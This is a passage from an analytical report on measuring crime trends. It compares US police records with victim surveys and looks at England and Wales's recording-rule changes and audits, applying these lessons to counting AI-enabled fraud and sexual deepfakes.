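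The two series also agree much better once the long-term trend is removed from each, as O'Brien had shown in earlier work that he defended in *Detrended UCR and NCS Crime Rates* (1991). A slow drift in capture probability would produce this pattern, because it distorts the long-term trend but largely preserves the year-to-year changes. A police series can therefore be a good guide to changes from one year to the next even when it is a bad guide to changes over decades.

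To judge whether the police records or the victim surveys were wrong, criminologists turned to homicide, because the police learn of nearly all homicides. If violence had been rising, homicide should have risen too. In a later paper, *UCR violent crime rates, 1958–2000* (2003), O'Brien wrote that recorded rape and aggravated assault rose steadily from the early 1960s to the early 1990s, with only occasional downturns, whereas homicide had no clear trend from the mid-1970s onwards. He concluded that for long periods the rise in the police figures reflected better reporting and recording rather than more violence.

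The algebra of the check is simple. If the capture probability for homicide is close to one, then

recorded assaults / recorded homicides = capture probability for assaults × (assaults / homicides)

When recorded assaults per homicide rise, either the police are recording a larger share of assaults or assaults have become less deadly. The check therefore replaces the constant-ratio assumption with the assumption that a steady share of assault victims die.

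The second assumption, that homicide and other violence rise and fall together, can fail too. Better emergency care turns some would-be homicides into aggravated assaults, which would raise recorded assaults relative to homicides even if police recording didn't change. But survivors can answer surveys, and the survey's assault rate was falling in the years when the police rate rose most clearly against it, so medicine can't explain the gap between the two series. Guns have the opposite effect, raising homicides relative to assaults. In 2020 homicides rose by about 30% while recorded violent crime as a whole rose only slightly, and Lohr reports that firearm deaths account for the entire increase in homicide between 2019 and 2022. An analyst who relied on homicide alone would have wrongly inferred a large unrecorded increase in violence in 2020.

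Even the homicide record isn't perfectly stable. Death certificates provide a second count, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles under a slightly broader definition. Lohr found that the FBI's rate was more than 90% of the CDC's in most years from 1993 to 2017, but only 85% in 2022. A drop from 90% to 85% would lower the FBI's homicide figures by about 6% with no change in killings. That error is small compared with those in the assault figures. The same check could work for AI if an incident list included one kind of harm that almost never goes unnoticed, such as deaths in driverless-car crashes.

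Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer made the homicide check more rigorous by correlating police and survey trends in serious violence with homicide over four decades. The survey trend followed homicide more closely, mainly because of the early years. They recommend the survey over police data for rape and aggravated assault from 1973 to the mid-1980s, a shorter period than O'Brien's two decades.

At least one well-known conclusion depends on the choice of series. Several researchers had linked the rise and fall of violence to children's exposure to leaded petrol about two decades earlier, and Reyes (2007) credited the removal of lead with a 56% decline in violent crime between 1992 and 2002. Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer found the link between the national trends when they used police data, but not when they used the victim survey or homicide data. Lead may still make individuals more violent, but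 the national trend in police data is poor evidence for this because it partly reflects how police kept records.

O'Brien's 1996 explanation focused on the police, but people's decisions to call them also changed. *Reporting crime to the police, 1973-2005* (Baumer and Lauritsen, 2010) used individual survey answers from those years to test whether similar crimes had become more likely to reach the police, allowing for changes in the kinds of incidents and in the survey's methods. Reporting had risen significantly for sexual assault and other assaults, among male and female victims, and whether or not the attacker was a stranger. It had also risen for burglary and theft.

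During the 1990s both sources showed crime falling, but the survey showed a steeper fall. Baumer and Lauritsen attribute about half of that difference to growth in reporting to the police, which slowed the fall in police counts. The other half must come from police recording, coverage or survey errors. Their estimate concerns the 1990s decline, so it doesn't settle how much of the earlier rise O'Brien explained correctly, but it makes an explanation based only on police practices harder to defend.

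### The disagreement over 2022

Since 1993, police records and victim surveys have shown broadly similar long-term trends, but they have sometimes differed in single years. In autumn 2023 the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported, from its victim survey, that serious violence had risen by 75% in 2022, from 5.6 to 9.8 victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. A month later the FBI reported, from police records, that violent crime had fallen by about 2%. *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down?* (Rosenfeld and Lauritsen, 2023) discusses this discrepancy.

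They suggested that part of the explanation might be a fall in reporting, since the share of serious violent crimes that reached the police dropped from about 52% to 48%. Lohr notes that this drop was not statistically significant. It is also far too small to reconcile the figures. Multiplying the survey's rates by those shares still leaves a rise of about 60% in violence reported to the police. Putting the figures on the same footing shows where the conflict lies:

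| Serious violence per 1,000 residents | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, all | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Survey, reported to police | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| FBI, first figures | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Police records and the victim survey nearly agree for 2022, but in 2021 the police apparently recorded over 50% more crime than victims had reported. The two sources had been close in most years since 2000, so the survey's 2021 figure was probably too low.

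There are good reasons to think the survey's 2021 rate may have been too low. The bureau assigns crimes to the year of the interview, so an assault in November 2021 that the victim described in February counted toward the 2022 figures. Lauritsen and Lopez found that violence rose notably in the second half of 2021. When they sorted crimes by the date they happened, the 2021 rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000. If the police heard of 52% of those crimes, the reported rate would be about 3.2 per 1,000, which closes more than half of the gap with the FBI's rate. The pandemic also disrupted the sample, because interviewers stopped visiting homes for several months in 2020 and could not sign up new households in person. Lohr suspects that the weighting did not fully make up for the loss of people who usually report more crime.

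The FBI's figures for 2021 were also weak, because the police forces that sent in data that year, when the FBI changed its reporting system, covered only about 65% of the population. The FBI estimated the rest. In autumn 2024 it issued new totals without explaining them. AllSides' *FBI quietly revised 2022 crime data to show violent offenses rose* (2024) gives these as 1,197,930 violent crimes in 2021 and 1,256,671 in 2022, a rise of 4.9%. The FBI had first announced a fall of 1.7%, as quoted in an opinion piece in the Miami Herald.

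RealClearInvestigations (2024) drew attention to the FBI's revision and reported 80,029 more violent crimes in 2022 than in 2021, but the revised totals differ by only 58,741. The larger number is evidently the swing from a fall of about 21,000 in the first figures to a rise of about 59,000 in the revised ones. The FBI had first put the 2022 total at 1,232,428, so about 24,000 of the swing came from crimes added to that year. The other 56,000 or so must have come from crimes removed from 2021, the year with the worst data.

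The crime analyst Jeff Asher argued against using 2021 as a baseline, in either its original or revised form. As of October 2024, the police in New York and Los Angeles had still not supplied figures for that year. He pointed out that the FBI revises past totals every year, though he too found the lack of an explanation frustrating. Excluding 2021, he saw a slight rise in violent crime in 2020 and a decline since.

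That is a sensible reading of the police data, but it doesn't show what happened between 2021 and 2022. A 75% jump in violence is very unlikely, because homicide fell in both the FBI's and the CDC's figures, and much of the survey's increase looks like a recovery from an artificially low base. A modest rise or fall in other violence would fit the evidence equally well.

Later revisions to crime counts raise the same problem as successive editions of Stanford's AI Index. Lohr reports that the FBI first put the number of violent crimes in 2023 at 1,218,467, then revised it to 1,278,301 a year later. The FBI's 2024 total of 1,211,345 is 5% below the revised 2023 figure but less than 1% below the original.

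### Errors in the survey

Surveys also miss some crimes, so they have a capture probability too. Interviewers can't question homicide victims, and some people won't tell them about a violent partner who may be in the next room. These omissions wouldn't distort a trend if the survey always missed the same share of crimes, but participation has fallen. Lohr puts the response rate at close to 90% in 1993 and 49% in 2024. In 2024 it was about 40% among people aged 18 to 24, who usually suffer the most crime. The bureau gives more weight to the young people who do answer, which corrects for their number but not for any difference between them and those who don't. If young people who go out a lot are harder to reach and more often attacked, the survey will miss more violence as participation falls.

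The survey's estimates are also less precise for rare crimes. It estimated 642,150 robberies in 2024, or 2.2 per 1,000 people, from a questionnaire given to 109,341 people, who probably described no more than about 240 robberies in total. A few dozen more or fewer would noticeably change the national figure. A survey of AI-enabled fraud would have the same problem if few people had experienced it.

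Estimates of reporting are even less reliable, because they divide those few cases further. Tapp and Coen found that the share of robberies reported to the police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes were statistically significant by the bureau's test, but it seems unlikely that victims changed their behaviour so much, in opposite directions, within a year. An analyst who used the robbery figures to correct an unchanged police count would conclude that robbery had fallen by 42%.

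Changes to the questions also create series breaks. The 1992 redesign aimed to help people recall more, and it produced higher rates for some kinds of violence, so figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. For the latest redesign, the bureau split the 2024 sample at random and gave each half a different questionnaire. Comparing Tapp and Coen's results with those in Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, shows how much the wording matters:

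| Victimizations in 2024 | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 |
| All violent crime | 23.3 | 28.7 |
| Property crime | 97.6 | 138.0 |

The rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, except for property crime, which is per 1,000 households. The new questions produced rates 23% higher for violent crime and 41% higher for property crime in the same year. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observed that the increase was generally greater for crimes that often go unreported. Comparing the 2025 violent crime rate from the new questions (25.7) with the 2024 rate from the old questions (23.3) gives a rise of 10%. With the new questions in both years, the rate fell by 10%, but that fall is not statistically significant.

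Serious violence fell by more, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000, or 25%. The FBI's count of violent crime also fell in 2025, by 9.3%, and its murder rate fell by 18.1%, according to Stateline's *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. Because all three measures fell, a real decline is much easier to believe than any change in 2022. The size of the decline is less certain. If the two years' samples are treated as independent, Truman and Tapp's standard errors give a range of about 3% to 47% for the fall in serious violence. That range doesn't account for refusals, or for a government shutdown that stopped interviews in October and November 2025. The bureau filled the gap by weighting the other four months of that half-year 1.5 times as heavily.

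## Surveys of AI-enabled fraud and sexual deepfakes

Surveys can ask people about robbery because most victims know it happened. Victims of AI-enabled harm may not know that AI was involved, or that anyone harmed them at all. Fraud and sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people, are a good test of whether victim surveys can work despite this problem, because both harms have many individual victims and counts of complaints or press reports to compare with the surveys.

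### The FBI's AI label

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for the year. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses (about 4%).

The label means only that a complaint contains a reference to AI. It covers someone who recognised a cloned voice and someone who merely suspected one. It could also cover someone who put money into a fake AI company whose founders used no AI at all. It leaves out anyone who answered a well-written scam email and never wondered how the fraudster wrote it. The FBI adds the label on top of an ordinary crime type, so it is possible to see where victims mention AI most:

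| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment. The FBI warns that chatbots can write such emails quickly. Yet business email compromise and phishing have the lowest shares in the table. A plausible reason is that readers can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email, whereas investment fraudsters often use fake videos of celebrities, which some victims later recognise as fake.

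Investment fraud caused more than $8 billion in losses, of which $632 million were AI-related. The FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraud involved no AI.

The 2025 figure also can't be compared with earlier years. The FBI's table of complaints from people aged 60 and over lists 3,143 AI-related complaints for 2025 but marks the category as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. Treating those two years as zeros would make the addition of a category look like a surge in crime.

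The next few years will be hard to interpret too, because victims and analysts take time to get used to a new category. In this invented example, the number of complaints about frauds that really used AI never changes:

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about frauds that used AI | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Victim mentions AI | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Analyst adds the label | 60% | 80% | 90% |
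| AI-related count | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |

The count triples in two years. Growth like this eventually slows, but the count alone doesn't show when. The FBI could make a fairer comparison by searching its 2023 and 2024 complaints for references to AI and labelling them by the 2025 rule. It would also need to allow for growth in all complaints, since those from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% in a year. Even then, the series would measure how often people mention AI, which could rise just because they hear about it more.

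### Fraud victims who never complain

The FBI can only label the complaints it receives, and most fraud victims do not complain to the government. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. It found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. Those complaints could go to the seller, a bank, a Better Business Bureau or a government agency, so the share reaching any one agency must be smaller.

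The 45% was stable across all three surveys, according to the abstract that Public Citizen posted. This gives some support to the constant-ratio assumption, but where victims complain could still have changed. If victims who used to call their bank started filling in a government form instead, the government's count would rise even if the amount of fraud and the share of victims who complain stayed the same.

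Complaint rates also differ between places. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval compared databases of victims that law enforcement had obtained in fraud cases with the people who had complained. Complaint rates were much lower in heavily Black and heavily Hispanic areas, and much higher in areas with more college graduates. If fraudsters turned to communities that complain less, complaints would fall even if the number of victims stayed the same. Raval's method could also measure how likely victims of AI fraud are to complain, whenever investigators obtain a list of the victims.

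The last FTC survey that Anderson used took place in 2017, before voice cloning was cheap and easy. The National Crime Victimization Survey also collected data on fraud from adults in late 2017. Neither survey measures how common AI-enabled fraud is now, but both could serve as a baseline for fraud as a whole.

### Press reports and surveys of deepfakes

Both press-based counts and recent surveys cover sexual deepfakes. The magazine WIRED and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, keep a map of cases in which someone used a "nudifier", an app that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude, against school pupils. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* announced the map, which then had 88 cases in 28 countries. By mid-July 2026, Indicator had raised the totals to 109 cases and 887 victims.

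The number of victims on the map therefore grew by more than a third. But Indicator asks readers to send in cases it has missed, so some of the 21 additions may be older cases. Many of the original articles also gave no number of victims, so the total would rise if later coverage supplied one.

Schools can also affect the count. *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes a case at an Iowa high school in which AI-generated nude images depicted 44 girls. The girls learned of the images when a school official notified their parents, and they say the official also warned them not to talk about it. If they had kept quiet, the press might never have heard of the case.

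Indicator calls its map "the tip of the iceberg" and cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. The map's count of 887 is less than a thousandth of that number, although the two figures cover different countries and settings.

Surveys reach victims no newspaper has written about, but their results vary widely. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. Of those adults, 1.2% said someone had created deepfake pornography of them, 1.3% said someone had shared it, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to share it. At least one of these was reported by 2.2%.

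The 1.2% for creation depends heavily on the wording. The survey first asked whether, since the age of 18, anyone had digitally altered an image to show the respondent in a nude or sexual way. Only people who said yes were then asked whether it was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 8.0% said yes to the first question in the same survey. That figure includes images made with ordinary photo-editing software. The 1.2% leaves out still images made with AI, which are what nudifiers typically produce. The share who would have reported an AI-generated image of any kind is probably between the two.

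Surveys of young people differ even more. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent of those aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. In a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, described in Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*, more than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent.

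| Respondents | Harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in ten countries, 2023 | Deepfake pornographic video made of them since age 18 | 1.2% |
| The same adults | Digitally altered nude or sexual image made of them since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Americans aged 13–17, 2024 | Deepfake nude made of them | 6% |
| Americans aged 13–18 | Sexual image made of them with AI, without consent | Over 33% |

The gap between the two surveys of teenagers is too large to be due to chance. With 557 respondents, a result of one third has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Differences in wording, recruitment or timing must account for most of the gap, and a chart of the two figures would appear to show at least a fivefold rise or fall.

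Even two surveys by the same organisation may not be comparable. In its 2023 survey of 1,040 Americans aged 9 to 17, Thorn (2024) found that about one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had made deepfake nudes of other children. In the 2024 survey, 10% of teenagers said they personally knew a victim. The first question was about makers and the second about victims, and the second survey left out younger children, so the similar figures do not show that nothing changed between the two years.

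Thorn surveys about 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 every year, and published *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) in July 2026. Repeating one deepfake question word for word in each wave would measure the trend far better than comparing the surveys in the table. In the 2025 wave, preteens said they were less likely than in past years to tell anyone, or get help in person, after an online sexual experience, which is a reason not to rely on reports alone.

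### Harm that victims don't recognise

People can only report harm they know about. Umbach and colleagues warn that many deepfake victims may never learn that the images exist. Someone who makes an image for private gratification has no reason to tell the person in it, and images may circulate only in closed groups on Discord or Reddit.

Other people may wrongly believe they are victims. Both errors affect the result of a survey:

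share who say yes = (share harmed × share of them who know) + (share not harmed × share of them who wrongly think they were)

Suppose fraudsters have used cloned voices to steal from 1% of adults, and 40% of those victims realise the voice was cloned. Another 0.5% of adults wrongly blame a cloned voice for an ordinary phone scam. The survey's rate would be about 0.9%, which is close to the truth only because the two errors nearly cancel out. If news stories about voice cloning then doubled the share of mistaken people to 1%, the rate would rise to about 1.4%, an increase of more than half with no new victims. Such mistakes distort the results more when the harm is rare, because nearly everyone in the sample has not experienced it and could wrongly report that they had.

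Only 28% of respondents to Umbach and colleagues' survey knew at least a little about deepfake pornography, so answers could change considerably as awareness spread. The differences between men's and women's answers may reflect this effect of awareness. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to report a digitally altered sexual image, but 2.2 times as likely to report that someone had created a deepfake video of them. Men were also nearly twice as likely to be "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography, which may have made them more likely to call a video a deepfake. It is also possible that blackmailers target men with fake videos more often.

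Secrecy may explain why only 10% of teenagers in Thorn's survey said they knew a victim, although 6% said they were victims themselves. If 6% of all teenagers were victims and they were spread evenly, someone who knew 30 other teenagers would have an 84% chance of knowing at least one victim. Either most victims tell almost nobody, or victims are concentrated in a few schools and friendship groups, or the 6% figure is too high.

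Better questions can reduce some of these problems. A fraud survey could ask whether a caller sounded exactly like a relative who later turned out not to have called, and let analysts judge whether the voice was a clone. A deepfake survey could focus on threats, because a threat works only if the victim hears it. Researchers can also ask people whether they have made deepfakes, since makers know what they made, although some will lie. In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents admitted creating deepfake pornography.

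A survey can also measure how many victims report the harm, as the crime survey does. Among victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse, 39% had gone to the police, an online safety agency, or a website or search engine, while 31% had told no one. If Umbach and colleagues repeated these questions, the answers could show whether a rise in reports came from more abuse or greater willingness to report it.

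### How many people to ask

Even with perfect questions, a small survey can miss a large change. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two waves is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of victims in the two waves. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of detecting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula gives about 3,800 people per wave for a rise from 2% to 3%, and about 39,000 per wave for a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

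Both are increases of 50%, but the second harm is one-tenth as common, so the survey has to include about ten times as many people to find the same number of victims. In each case, the first wave would include just under 80 victims and the second wave about 115.

The FTC's 2017 survey had 3,715 respondents, almost enough for the first comparison. Thorn's 2024 survey included about 770 teenagers, so a second survey of the same size could reliably detect a rise from 6% only if the new figure were about 10% or more.

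The formula assumes simple random samples, which real surveys rarely have. Umbach and colleagues weighted each country by its population, so an American's answer counted for far more than a Belgian's. This made their margins of error about 1.7 times as wide as those of a simple random sample of the same size, so their 16,693 respondents gave only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 5,500. A survey with the same design would need roughly three times the sample sizes above, or about 117,000 people per wave for the rarer harm, which is nearly half the annual sample of the National Crime Victimization Survey.

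Surveying more people would not correct for those who refuse to answer. In the United States, 3.0% of respondents chose "prefer not to say" for every question about image-based abuse, and the researchers counted them as non-victims. That share is more than twice the 1.2% of respondents across the ten countries who reported a deepfake video, so a change in how many victims decline to answer could hide a trend or look like one.

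Umbach and colleagues asked about anything that had happened since the age of 18, and the share of people who say yes to such a question can rise even if the number of new victims each year stays the same. If 0.4% of adults became victims for the first time each year, starting from none, the share who had ever been victims would triple from 0.4% after one year to about 1.2% after three. Asking only about the past 12 months avoids this problem, but fewer people will say yes, so detecting a rise in the yearly rate from 0.4% to 0.6% would take about 19,500 people in each wave.

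### Which AI harms a survey can track

A large survey that repeats the same questions word for word could track threats to publish sexual deepfakes, as well as fake nudes that spread through a school and come to the victim's attention. It could also track calls from fraudsters imitating a relative, if enough people receive them. Teenagers are harder to survey than adults because a parent usually has to agree. Thorn recruited its respondents under 18 through their caregivers, so some victims who had kept the abuse from their family may have chosen not to take part.

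Surveys can't count images that victims never discover, or show how many phishing emails a language model wrote. They also work poorly for very rare harms such as deaths, for biased decisions that look like ordinary rejections, and for political deepfakes, which may mislead millions of people without any of them noticing.

The most useful figure for fraud may be the total number of victims, whether or not AI was involved. If 2% of adults lost money to impostors both last year and this year, but the share of those cases involving AI rose from a tenth to a half, AI-enabled fraud would have grown fivefold while the number of people cheated stayed the same. A survey could detect this by asking everyone about impostor fraud first and then about AI, whereas the FBI's AI label would show only the increase in AI-enabled fraud.

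## When police changed how they record crime in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Over roughly the same decade, the national victim survey's estimate of violence fell by a third. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes both series, and its *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes the rise in police-recorded crime largely to better recording. That explanation can be tested because the recording rules changed on known dates and inspectors have repeatedly checked how many reported crimes the police record.

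### The 1998 counting rules

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, tells police forces which offences to count and how many to count per event. On 1 April 1998 it added some less serious offences and put more emphasis on counting one crime per victim. These changes caused a series break, which is a jump in a count that comes from a change in rules, definitions or coverage. The new rules raised the count of violence against the person by 118%, sexual offences by 4% and robbery by 1%, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament.

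The Home Office published the first year's total under both sets of rules:

| Year to March | Rules | Recorded crimes | Change from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Old | 4,545,337 | |
| 1999 | Old | 4,481,817 | −1.4% |
| 1999 | New | 5,109,104 | +12.4% |

Donnelly reported in *Rise in number of crimes* that the home secretary, Jack Straw, celebrated a fall in crime on the day the headline figure rose by 12%. Straw was right that crime had fallen on a like-for-like comparison.

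Dividing the new count for 1999 by the old one gives 1.14, which is called a bridging factor. Counting a whole year twice is expensive, so statisticians can instead take a sample of case files and code each one under both rules. If the sample contains 10,000 offences under the old rule and 12,000 under the new one, the factor is 1.2. The correction is then

corrected growth = (C₂ / C₁) / bridging factor

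where C₁ is the last count under the old rule and C₂ the first under the new one. Suppose the count goes from 11,000 to 14,300, a rise of 30%. Dividing 14,300 by 1.2 gives about 11,900, so the corrected rise is only about 8%.

Each kind of offence needs its own correction factor. *Recorded Crime Statistics England and Wales, April 1999 to March 2000* (Povey, Cotton and Sisson, 2000) reports that recorded violence fell by 10% in the year to March 1999. Comparing that year's count under the new rules with the previous year's count under the old rules would have shown violence nearly doubling, because the factor for violence was 2.18 and 0.90 × 2.18 is 1.96. Dividing that by the factor for all crime, 1.14, would still have left an apparent rise of 72%.

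Organizations that keep AI incident records could use the same method. The OECD, for example, could run its old and new software on the same month of news articles and publish separate factors for incidents and hazards. Analysts of US crashes involving automated vehicles also face a change in reporting rules.

### Recording on the victim's word

The 1998 rules did not settle whether police had to record a reported crime. Forces had different policies on this, as a minister acknowledged in Hansard (2002). In 2000 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police, found that the forces it examined had correctly recorded only 55% to 85% of the crimes they should have.

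Chief constables and the Home Office responded with the National Crime Recording Standard, which took effect in April 2002. It requires police to record a crime against a victim if the reported facts probably amount to one and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. The victim's belief that a crime happened is usually enough, even if the victim won't give a name and the police can't prove anything.

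The Home Office estimated that the standard raised total recorded crime by 10% in 2002–03 (Hansard, 2004). Its effect on recorded violence was larger. Recorded violent crime rose by 22% that year, according to 4NI's *Official figures show violent crime on the increase* (2003), but the Home Office put the rise at 2% after allowing for the standard, so the standard must have added about 20%.

For total crime, the correction brought the police figures close to the survey. *Crime in England and Wales* (Simmons and Dodd, 2003) reported that recorded crime fell by 3% after adjustment, while crime in the victim survey fell by 2%. But the two sources differ over a longer period. A minister's answer in Hansard's *Recorded Crime* put recorded crime in 2002–03 at about the same level as in 1997–98, after removing the effects of both rule changes. Simmons and Dodd found that survey crime fell by 25%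 over about the same five years. Victims may have become more willing to call the police, crimes that the survey doesn't cover may have risen, or the corrections may have been too small.

### When police change gradually

A bridging factor works best if everyone switches to the new rule on the day it takes effect. But police may start early because they know it is coming, or take years to learn it. In this invented example, people report 100,000 crimes every year, and the share that police record rises from 60% to 90%. The new rule officially begins in year three. Coding a sample under both rules gives a factor of 1.5 (90% divided by 60%).

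| | Share recorded | Police count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60% | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Year two | 70% | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Year three | 80% | 80,000 | 53,333 |
| Year four | 90% | 90,000 | 60,000 |

Reported crime stays constant, but the corrected series rises by 17%, falls by 24% and then rises by 13%. Measuring the factor from the jump in year three doesn't help, because the count rises only from 70,000 to 80,000. That gives a factor of 1.14, which still leaves year four 31% above year one. Dividing each year's count by the share of reported crimes that police recorded that year solves the problem, but that share has to be measured every year.

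According to PSNI's *Recorded Crime in Northern Ireland* (2003), Northern Ireland's police had largely met the main aims of the 2002 standard during the previous year. Their recorded crime rose by only 1.9% in 2002–03, so dividing that year's count by England's factor of 1.10 would probably have made crime appear to fall when it had not.

### Comparing police records with the survey

The British victim survey began in 1981 and, like its American counterpart, asks victims whether the police learned of each crime. ONS uses the answers to calculate a ratio for offences that both sources cover, such as domestic burglary, bicycle theft and assault:

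ratio = crimes recorded by police / survey crimes that came to police attention

As in the United States, the two sources cover slightly different victims. The police count includes crimes against businesses and children under 16, which the main survey leaves out, so the ratio doesn't reliably measure the share of crimes recorded in any one year. But if this mismatch stays constant, a change in the ratio indicates that the share recorded has changed. A change in victims' willingness to call the police doesn't affect the ratio, because the survey figure includes only crimes the police knew about.

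HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014) gives the ratio over three decades:

| Period | Recorded-to-survey ratio |
|---|---|
| Before the 1998 and 2002 changes | 50–62% |
| First years after the 2002 standard | About 90% |
| 2011–12 and 2012–13 | 71% |
| 2013–14 | 81% |

The ratio rose from 62% to 90%, an increase of 45%, while the official factors for 1998 and 2002 multiply to 1.25, an increase of only 25%. The two need not match, because the factors cover all recorded crime and the ratio covers only some of it. But gradual adoption of the recording changes would produce a gap in this direction, so the gap supports the idea that the official corrections were too small.

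The ratio then drifted down. Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, police-recorded crime fell by 32% while comparable survey crime fell by 19%, so the police figures exaggerated the decline. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, had checked police recording four times between 2003 and 2007, then stopped. HMIC thinks the end of these audits probably contributed to the drift, as police came under pressure to meet targets for reducing crime. But inspectors found relatively little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation, and mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules.

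In 2013–14 the ratio of recorded crime to survey crime recovered ten points in a year. Crime measured by the survey fell by 14%, but recorded crime fell by only 2% because the police were recording a larger share of crimes. ONS says public criticism had made forces follow the recording rules more closely, and HMIC accepts this explanation.

That criticism included testimony to MPs in late 2013 by serving and former officers, who said some forces routinely manipulated their figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority removed the "National Statistics" label, which certifies that figures meet its quality standards, from police-recorded crime. The label is now called "accredited official statistics". The government continued to publish the figures as ordinary official statistics.

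### The 2014 audit

A recording audit can measure what share of reported crimes the police record, without the need for a victim survey. HMIC audited all 43 forces between December 2013 and August 2014, using incidents from the year to October 2013. It chose a period before it announced the inspection so that officers couldn't improve their recording in response.

HMIC sampled incidents by the label the call-handler first gave them, because sampling by the final label would have missed cases such as a burglary that an officer later relabelled a "suspicious incident". Robbery and sexual offences each make up only about 2% of recorded crime, so HMIC included extra cases of both and weighted the results to correct for this. Auditors listened to the calls, decided which crimes the rules required the police to record, and checked whether the police had recorded them. Police forces could challenge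 the auditors' decisions.

| How the report reached the police | Crimes to record | Crimes recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged as an incident, usually after a call | 6,081 | 4,922 | 81% |
| Taken directly by a crime-recording centre | 799 | 783 | 98% |
| Held on separate systems, often in specialist units | 912 | 500 | 55% |

HMIC estimated that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, give or take two percentage points, or more than 800,000 crimes a year. They failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, but only 11% of burglaries. Police also cancelled some crime records on the grounds that no crime had happened. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these decisions, all about rape, violence or robbery, and found that 664 were wrong.

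Auditors can only find reports that left some record. At one police station, an inspector was at the front counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, £40 and her phone. The clerk told her that he couldn't record a crime without the phone's serial number, which the rules don't require. If the inspector hadn't been there, auditors would have had no way to find her report. The national estimate also leaves out the separate systems in the last row of the table, so the true share recorded was probably below 81%.

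HMIC noted that its audit figure of 81% matched the ratio for 2013–14. The match is partly coincidence, because the audited year included five months of 2012–13, when the ratio was 71%. Weighting the two ratios by month gives about 77%, which is still close enough to 81% to suggest that both methods detected the same problem.

An audit of the AI Incident Database could work the same way. Independent coders could take a random sample of submissions, apply the database's definition and check which ones led to an entry. Repeating this each year would show whether the editors had become stricter or more lenient, but it would not reveal harms that nobody submitted.

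### The rise in recorded violence

Recorded crime rose after the audit. In October 2017 newspapers reported an annual increase of 13%, with violence up 19%, while the survey suggested that crime was falling (Ashmore, in *Police recorded crime rises 13%*). Bell (2017), writing for ONS in *Crime*, pointed to better police recording as the most important factor. But ONS did not think better recording had much to do with the increases in burglary and vehicle theft, which police had already recorded fairly well.

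HMIC, renamed HMICFRS when it began to inspect fire services, has continued its audits. The changes in HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* make it possible to calculate how much better recording would raise the counts if reported crime stayed the same:

| | Recorded, 2014 audit | Recorded, 2023–25 | Effect on count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 80.5% | 94.8% | +18% |
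| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% | +40% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% | +29% |

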